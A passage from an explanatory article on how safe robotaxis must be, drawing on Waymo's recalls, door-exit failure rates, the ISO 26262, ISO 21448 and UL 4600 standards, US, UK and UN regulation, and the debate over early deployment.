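"Isolated" is a fair description of the incidents relative to all of Waymo's driving. The company recorded 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. At September's rate, its cars would have completed about 2 million rides in California alone in that time, or roughly 185,000 per event. But most rides never come near a closed freeway lane. To use invented numbers, if the cars encountered 1,000 such closures in those weeks, they entered about 1% of them, and if they encountered 100, they entered 11%. The DMV was concerned with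 the rate per closure, because the people at risk work in the closed lanes.

### How wide a situation to define

Waymo restricted its freeway driving three times in seven months, each time after its cars made somewhat different mistakes. They ignored closure signs on ramps in April and drove between cones in May. In November, they entered another closed section and tried to pass a moving police roadblock. A company that defines situations narrowly could count these separately, correct each one and truthfully report success, even though its cars had repeatedly failed in one broader situation, "lanes closed to traffic".

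The definition matters for school buses too. Waymo's recall covered a single cause, an incorrect assessment that the car was in the way. NHTSA's investigation covered every case in which a Waymo passed a bus with its stop arm out for any reason, which would include a mistake by remote staff. The broad definition is more useful to the public, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause, but engineers still need the narrow one to find out what to repair.

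The recall reports also describe a similar conflict between rules. Keeping out of a bus's way is normally considerate, and steering away from hazards on a freeway is normally safe, but each rule caused trouble in a rare situation where another rule should have taken priority. Either rule would probably have worked well in a test in ordinary traffic.

Waymo has also had trouble with other rare conditions. Another 2026 recall, published by NHTSA, covered 3,791 cars whose software could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

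### The same software in every car

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, while human drivers' mistakes vary in kind and location. Of the 24 closed-lane events in the table, 18 happened on four days. When one car misread a line of cones, other cars that reached it were likely to misread it too.

Suppose robotaxis meet stopped school buses 5,000 times a week, and 50 of these encounters happen at one awkward bus stop. The software passes the bus illegally every time at that stop and never does so anywhere else, so its failure rate is 1%. Human drivers with the same failure rate would also pass 50 buses illegally each week, but at stops all over the city, including about one every two weeks at the awkward stop. With robotaxis, the children at that one stop bear all of the risk.

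Self-driving cars can fail repeatedly in particular situations and still have a good crash record. Waymo knew of no collisions from either the school-bus fault or the closed-lane events, so neither added to its count of injury crashes.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars within 18 days of deciding to correct the school-bus fault. No campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly or ensure that they all remembered the lesson. Repeated errors are also easier to notice. Engineers found the school-bus fault when they investigated a rise in such incidents, whereas a single mistake by one car might have gone unnoticed.

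The school-bus record supports only part of this argument. The correction reached the whole fleet quickly, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened afterwards. A shared correction helps only if it removes the cause, and it may leave other causes in place. Updates can also spread new faults across the fleet. Waymo's cars began driving off in front of school buses because a routine update had changed their predictions, and most of the fleet received that update within about a month of its release. Waymo then took another two months to correct the fault. A company can reduce this risk by giving new software to a few cars first, but those cars may not encounter enough school buses to reveal the fault.

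### Situations that a door average would hide

A door system could have the same weakness. The next table divides a million passenger exits into five non-overlapping groups. A failure is an exit at which the car lets a passenger step into danger or wrongly keeps them inside. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Exits | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exit in daylight | 890,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
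| Darkness | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Bike lane beside the kerb | 8,000 | 1 in 400 | 20 |
| Child getting out without an adult | 1,500 | 1 in 100 | 15 |
| Wheelchair user | 500 | 1 in 20 | 25 |

The car handles about 99.992% of exits correctly. The last three groups make up only 1% of exits but account for 60 of the 79 failures. Their average failure rate is 0.6%, about 76 times the overall rate.

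In this car, someone who takes ten ordinary daytime rides a week would expect one failure in about 190 years, while a wheelchair user who rides as often would expect one every two weeks. The average failure rate is almost meaningless for her because all her rides fall in the group with the highest failure rate.

A bike lane beside the kerb makes it dangerous to open a door on that side as well as on the traffic side. In the dark, a passenger who glances over their shoulder is less likely to see something the car has missed. A child may ignore a warning on a screen or not know how to work an override. Passengers with impaired hearing can miss an alert that only makes a sound, and those with impaired sight can miss one that only shows a light.

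A wheelchair user, like a passenger on crutches, may need extra time to get clear of the car. If she takes a minute to leave by a ramp, a cyclist riding at 6 metres a second covers 360 metres, which is further than a car's sensors can usually detect along a busy street. A check made just before the door opens therefore cannot cover the whole exit, however good the sensors are. The car would have to keep monitoring the street and warn the cyclist as well as the passenger. If the system allows everyone only seven seconds to get clear, it will make the same mistake with wheelchair users in every city.

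Combinations of features are even harder to test. If 1 exit in 10 is in the dark, 1 in 125 is beside a bike lane and 1 in 2,000 involves a wheelchair, and these are unrelated, all three coincide once in 2.5 million exits. At one exit per ride, this combination would occur about once every seven weeks in Waymo's California fleet. Ten such features would give 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a company to stage them all. It could start with those in which one feature removes a safeguard needed for another, such as darkness beside a bike lane.

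Keeping the cars out of a difficult situation is sometimes the best answer. Riders can usually make the same trip without a freeway, and a robotaxi can often drive a little further to a kerb with no bike lane. But a company could also improve its worst-group figure by turning away wheelchair users or children travelling alone, which would leave them with no service. To reveal this, a company would have to publish, for each group, the number of rides it refuses and the number of exits that go wrong.

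## How an acceptable failure rate is set

No company can build a door system that never fails, so someone has to decide which failures are tolerable. Engineers work mainly from three published standards, none of which sets an acceptable error rate for a self-driving car as a whole. The law does not set one either, and instead uses phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "careful and competent", which regulators and courts have to apply to particular cars.

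### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its second edition dates from 2018. Suppose a fault in the door controller releases the lock although the car has detected a cyclist. Engineers place the fault in a specific situation and rate three things:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
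- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the situation arises. Most drivers meet an E1 situation less than once a year, an E3 situation at least once a month and an E4 situation on almost every drive.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of them can. At C2, at least 90% can, and at C3, fewer than 90%.

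The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. If none of their numbers is zero, the sum gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

The next table applies this to two door hazards, using invented rates. A robotaxi gives 25 rides a day, a cyclist is close to the car at 1% of exits, and half of passengers do not look before opening the door. One ride in 100 million involves a fire with a passenger on board.

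| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door released into a cyclist's path | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| Door held shut in a fire, no manual release | S3 | E1 | C3 | ASIL A |
| Door held shut in a fire, with a release that 95% of passengers find in time | S3 | E1 | C2 | Quality management only |

The fire gets the lower rating because it is so rare for any one car. A single robotaxi giving 25 rides a day would have such a fire about once in 11,000 years, and an engineer might even argue for E0, which would remove the hazard from the analysis. But California's robotaxis would have one about every five years at Waymo's September 2026 rate of about 51,000 rides a day. An exposure scale based on one driver's experience can make a hazard look negligible even when the company running the fleet should expect it to happen.

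The last two rows differ only in the override. A manual release improves the controllability rating because it gives the passenger a way to escape, but it does not make fires rarer or less deadly. ISO 26262 allows engineers to count such a measure only if it is sufficiently independent of the system they are rating. A cable-operated lever qualifies, unlike a second electric button on the same power supply.

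A Tesla owner's complaint illustrates the difference. The owner's 2022 Model 3 lost power in a frontal collision, and the electric door mechanism stopped working, according to NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026). That model has an unlabelled mechanical lever at each front door and no mechanical release at the back, where robotaxi passengers often sit. A crash like this one, or a battery fire, can cause both the emergency and the door fault, which the ratings above wrongly treat as unrelated.

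A designer who claims C2 or C1 for a lever needs evidence that passengers can find it. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, about 30 volunteers in a row would have to get out in time to support a claim that 90% of passengers can do so, and about 300 to support 99%. Because robotaxi passengers have no training, the volunteers should never have seen the car, and ideally some should be children.

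The override increases the danger to the cyclist without changing the ASIL for the first hazard. If the car correctly holds the door and the passenger pulls the lever anyway, the lock has not malfunctioned. ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. For ASIL C, a dangerous failure of this kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours of operation. The standard has no equivalent figure for a camera that has no fault but does not detect a cyclist.

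### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but perceives or decides badly, and from misuse that the designers could reasonably have foreseen. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

Engineers first describe what the door system should do and where its limits lie. They then look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a limit into dangerous behaviour. For the door, these might include an unlit bicycle, a van that hides the bike lane, or a passenger who has learned to pull the handle twice. The engineers change the design or restrict its use, test the known situations, and search for unknown ones through simulation and driving. After release, they keep monitoring the cars.

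The standard sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether anybody knows about them. Engineers can test and fix the known dangerous ones. Evidence about the unknown dangerous ones can only be indirect, such as a long stretch of varied driving that turns up no new ones.

A company also has to choose an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it will tolerate, and work back from it to a target for the system. Suppose it accepts one serious dooring per 100 million exits, which at California's September rate would be one every five and a half years. With the same invented rates as before, a cyclist is close at 1% of exits and half of passengers do not look. Suppose also that one in ten dangerous openings hits the cyclist and one in ten of those collisions is serious. If the car misses a share *m* of close cyclists, the rate of serious doorings per exit is

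0.01 × *m* × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005*m*.

This meets the criterion if the car misses at most one cyclist in 5,000 (*m* ≤ 0.0002). If cyclists were close at 5% of exits, the car could miss at most one in 25,000.

### Why the two hazards need different targets

The same criterion gives an absurd result for fires. If one exit in 100 million involves a fire and every trapped passenger dies, a car that trapped its passenger in every fire would cause one death per 100 million exits, which is exactly the limit.

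A single accuracy target for all door decisions is no better. The car that never opens its doors in a fire could still decide correctly at 99.999999% of exits. A car that detected no cyclists could reach 99%, because no cyclist is coming at 99% of exits. To detect either failure, a company has to measure separately how often the car responds correctly when there is a cyclist and when there is a fire.

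Designers cannot just tighten both targets, because a measure that helps meet one can make the other harder to meet. Suppose the car releases a held door whenever a smoke sensor goes off, and the sensor gives a false alarm at 1 exit in 100. The car will then release the door in 1 in 100 cases where it has correctly detected a cyclist, which is 50 times the permitted miss rate. To keep these releases to a tenth of the permitted miss rate, designers would need a sensor that gives a false alarm at no more than 1 exit in 50,000. A mechanical lever avoids part of this problem because it leaves the judgement about smoke to the passenger.

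### The safety case

UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from 2023, calls for a safety case instead of a level calculated from ratings. A safety case is the company's structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument has to address, and it also calls for independent assessment.

For the door, the main claim might be that passengers can leave without unreasonable risk to themselves or others. Under it would come narrower claims, each with evidence:

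- The car misses no more than 1 in 5,000 close cyclists, according to staged tests and human review of recordings.
- Nearly all passengers can open the door without power, according to trials with first-time riders.
- The fallback does not leave passengers in a fast traffic lane, or help arrives quickly when it does.

An assessor then looks for gaps in the evidence. The trials may have included no wheelchair users, or the reviewers may have seen only the recordings in which the car had detected something.

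UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show after release whether each claim still holds. If reviewers check 50,000 nearby cyclists and find that the car missed 30, when the claim allows about ten, the claim is probably false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company can act before the first injury.

Safety specialist Philip Koopman helped write UL 4600. In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, he credits Fred Perkins of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, with raising the issue of passengers who urgently need to get out during discussions of the standard. A safety case can cover concerns like this, which can't be derived from a formula. Its weakness is that the company writes the argument, chooses the acceptable risk and usually pays the assessor, so a well-organised case can still defend a poor target.

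### Self-certification and recall in the United States

US law does not require any of these standards, and the government does not approve car designs in advance. NHTSA sets performance requirements, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates certified vehicles that appear not to comply.

After the sale, a second test applies under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles that breach a standard or have a safety defect. The law defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, but it gives no number for how much risk is unreasonable. The definition includes "nonoperational safety", so it can cover a car that is standing still with its doors shut. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a "significant number" of failures can show a defect, and that what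 counts as significant depends on the facts, including how severe the consequences are. A recall can happen before anyone is hurt, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

The federal door standard still does little to help people get out. When the owner of the Model 3 argued that the hidden lever violated the standard, NHTSA replied that it does not specify how an emergency release must be labelled or where it must be located. In July 2026, the agency declined to open a defect investigation. It had found only one complaint of this kind among about 179,000 cars, and that complaint was about the car in the petition.

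That is a low rate per car, but passengers need the lever only after a loss of power. Nobody has counted how often that happens, so we can't tell from one complaint whether the lever fails one in 1,000 of the people who need it or one in two. NHTSA did accept that a release that is hard to find can trap people in a fire, and it granted a separate petition to begin work on a standard for "robust and obvious" ways out of all motor vehicles. Kovac (2026) reports in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that a new rule could take years.

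### The Cybercab audit

Tesla's Cybercab has tested the other half of the American system, certification. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and many federal standards assume a human driver. Tesla nevertheless certified that the car meets every standard that applies. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, on 3 September 2026, the day it gives for the start of commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) singles out how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

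A week later, the agency issued a legal demand called a special order. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the order contained 21 requests, that Tesla had to answer under oath, and that penalties for failing to answer fully and truthfully could reach $139 million. A manufacturer may not certify a car if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

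One request concerns the braking standard, which requires a foot control for the service brakes. Others concern mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It answered, but its public filing is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The confidentiality is not evidence that the car breaks the rules, since NHTSA can read the answers, but it prevents anyone else from checking Tesla's reasoning.

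Tesla's probable defence is that a rule written for human drivers has no purpose in a car without a driver. This is plausible for mirrors but weaker for brakes, because a driverless car still has to stop, and a passenger might want a way to stop it. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) compares the case to that of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox self-certified a car that has no manual controls in 2022, spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA, and then applied for an exemption. It received one in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab*. The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, which Tesla avoids if its certification stands.

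NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to adapt its standards to automated vehicles, including rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. It says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. Even if NHTSA changes the rules as Tesla wants, Tesla may therefore still have broken the ones that applied in September. Whatever its outcome, the audit will provide little evidence about whether the Cybercab opens its doors at the right moment, because a car can have every required part and still release a door in front of a cyclist.

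### A careful and competent driver

In Britain, a vehicle passes the self-driving test under section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

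"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is a higher standard than average human driving. Drivers can meet it despite some misses, since even a careful driver can fail to see an unlit cyclist, but they can't meet it if they never check.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says they will help decide which vehicles may use public roads. The consultation closed on 9 September, and Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. The principles will also guide annual reviews of each fleet's performance, which could catch problems that appear only after approval.

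One draft principle requires self-driving vehicles to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, both of which cover door opening. British regulations already forbid anyone to open a vehicle's door, or "cause or permit" it to be opened, in a way that injures or endangers somebody, and the Highway Code tells people to check for cyclists first. It would therefore be sensible for a self-driving car to release its doors as a careful taxi driver would, although it is unclear who "permits" the opening when software unlocks the door. The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services, whose holders must report on how they safeguard passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people.

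The United Nations rules adopted on 24 June 2026 use a similar benchmark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members belong to two different treaties.

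The first form is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It will bind every party to the agreement except those that object or opt out, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice. The second is a global technical regulation, which takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law, as the law firm Sidley notes. The United States planned to publish the draft for public comment, so the rules do not currently determine whether an American robotaxi is safe enough.

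Manufacturers will have to produce a safety case, run a safety management system and report on cars in service. The rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, one of the drafting group's chairs explained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The guidance also covers interactions between the system and its users, so it covers decisions about doors, but an approval authority will have to judge how good those decisions must be.

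More specific door rules may follow from a review of older UN regulations. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R11* (2026) would extend the regulation on latches and locks to vehicles without a driver or manual controls, and would require door-closure warnings and locking devices on some of these vehicles. These requirements mainly address doors that are open when they should be shut. They are less relevant to the Wuhan passengers, who could not get out safely, or the Model 3 owner, whose door would not open.

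### Whether beating the average is enough

These legal tests reflect a dispute about how good a driverless car must be before a company may deploy it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled US road deaths over several decades under many assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve. For each set of assumptions, they compared allowing cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and in some it saved over half a million more in the long run.

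In an example with invented numbers, human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and robotaxis that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving. The robotaxis would prevent 400 deaths a year, so deploying them ten years later would mean 4,000 more deaths. Early deployment could save many more lives if the experience also makes later cars safer.

Early deployment could also backfire. Suppose cars 75% safer than humans will eventually do half of the driving and prevent 15,000 deaths a year. If a scandal over an early, mediocre car delays that stage by a little over three months, the delay cancels out the 4,000 lives saved. The argument therefore depends on how early crashes affect public trust and the pace of improvement, both of which are hard to predict.

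Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to judging safety by the average alone. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver does. A person who runs a red light and injures someone cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defense. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they add that safety has to include legal and ethical limits as well as total risk.

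A manoeuvre can be unacceptable no matter how many miles the cars have driven without incident. One example comes from the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A careful human driver who had just hit someone would not have moved the car before finding out where the person was.

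Koopman and Widen's concern about shifting risk is separate from negligence. If human drivers in a city killed 90 vehicle occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and robotaxis would kill 60 occupants and 20 cyclists, total deaths would fall by a fifth but cyclist deaths would double. Koopman and Widen would not accept the lower total as sufficient justification for the additional cyclist deaths.

A supporter of early deployment can reply that refusing these cars also has victims, the 30 occupants the cars would have saved. Their deaths are just as real even though they are harder to identify. Courts can hold companies liable for negligent driving without keeping the cars off the road, and companies can use data from deployment to protect cyclists better.

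Koopman and Widen's best argument against a policy of admitting cars that are 10% safer is that nobody knows in advance which cars meet that standard. Estimates put the distance needed to prove even a 20% improvement at billions of miles, so in practice the policy would admit cars that a company merely believes are slightly better. Besides admitting or banning a car, regulators can allow it on some roads, require a fix for a known weakness, and make the company pay for the harm it causes.

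The two positions are largely compatible, and the British Act combines them by requiring both careful driving and safer roads overall. The remaining disagreement is about how much delay a duty of care would cause. If a company would need ten years to make its cars careful in every rare situation, Kalra and Groves have a strong case. For decisions about doors, the delay is likely to be much shorter, because a company can often add a lever or have the car stop at a different kerb without solving perception in general.

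Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below its human benchmark, which is also well past the modest advantage that Kalra and Groves defended. But Waymo writes that the purpose of this comparison is "not to establish what is or is not a reasonable level of safety". It makes that judgement before each release, using its own approval guidelines and a safety case, and then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. Some of its tests before release compare the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which is closer to the British benchmark than to the average driver. Using the 82% figure to settle an argument about doors would go beyond how Waymo uses it.

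### Reasons for a stricter limit

There may be reason to hold a car's decisions about passengers to a stricter standard than its driving. People often cite the loss of control. A driver can brake when she senses danger, but a robotaxi passenger cannot, and a door hold also prevents her from leaving. This is a good reason to be strict about locks and powered doors, but not about simple warnings, which passengers can ignore. It also fails to distinguish robotaxis from trains and planes, where people accept having no control. People do expect trains and planes to be very safe, but that may have more to do with how many people can die at once.

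The acceptable failure rate may also depend on whether people consented to the risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them freely. Later researchers questioned that ratio, and what people tolerate does not by itself show what they ought to tolerate. Consent still gives a passing cyclist a better claim to protection than the passenger, because the passenger at least chose the ride. This could even justify keeping the door locked more often. The passenger's claim is stronger if nobody told her that the car could lock her in, or if she is a child. But consent cannot be a general requirement, because every driver imposes some risk on strangers who never agreed to it.

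Who bears the harm also matters. If a company saves money by using a cheaper sensor and a cyclist loses the use of an arm as a result, adding up the harms and benefits hides the unfairness of injuring one person for another's gain. The same objection applies if the car traps a passenger to protect others from a small risk. But the objection isn't specific to decisions that affect passengers, since ordinary driving also puts pedestrians at risk. It also can't settle cases where two people are both in danger. If the cabin is filling with smoke as a cyclist approaches, keeping the door locked endangers the passenger and unlocking it could injure the cyclist, though neither did anything wrong.

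The existence of a cheap, safer alternative seems the most useful of the four reasons, because it shows what the company should have done. In a well-known version from US negligence law, Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that people should take a precaution when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a robotaxi gives 100,000 rides in its lifetime, with one fire per 100 million rides as before. The chance of a fire with a passenger on board is then 1 in 1,000 over the car's life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so a release that saved the passenger nine times out of ten would be worth about $11,700 per car. A mechanical lever costs far less, so the car that trapped everyone in every fire fails this test, even though it met the limit of one death per 100 million exits.

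The calculation has to include the harm the alternative causes. If one passenger in 10,000 used the lever to step out into fast traffic, the lever could cause more deaths than fires do, and the designer would need a better one, perhaps with a short delay while the car is on an expressway. In some cases, such as when an attacker has blocked the car, every option that would free the passenger at once may endanger someone else, so a stricter limit would not help designers decide what to build.
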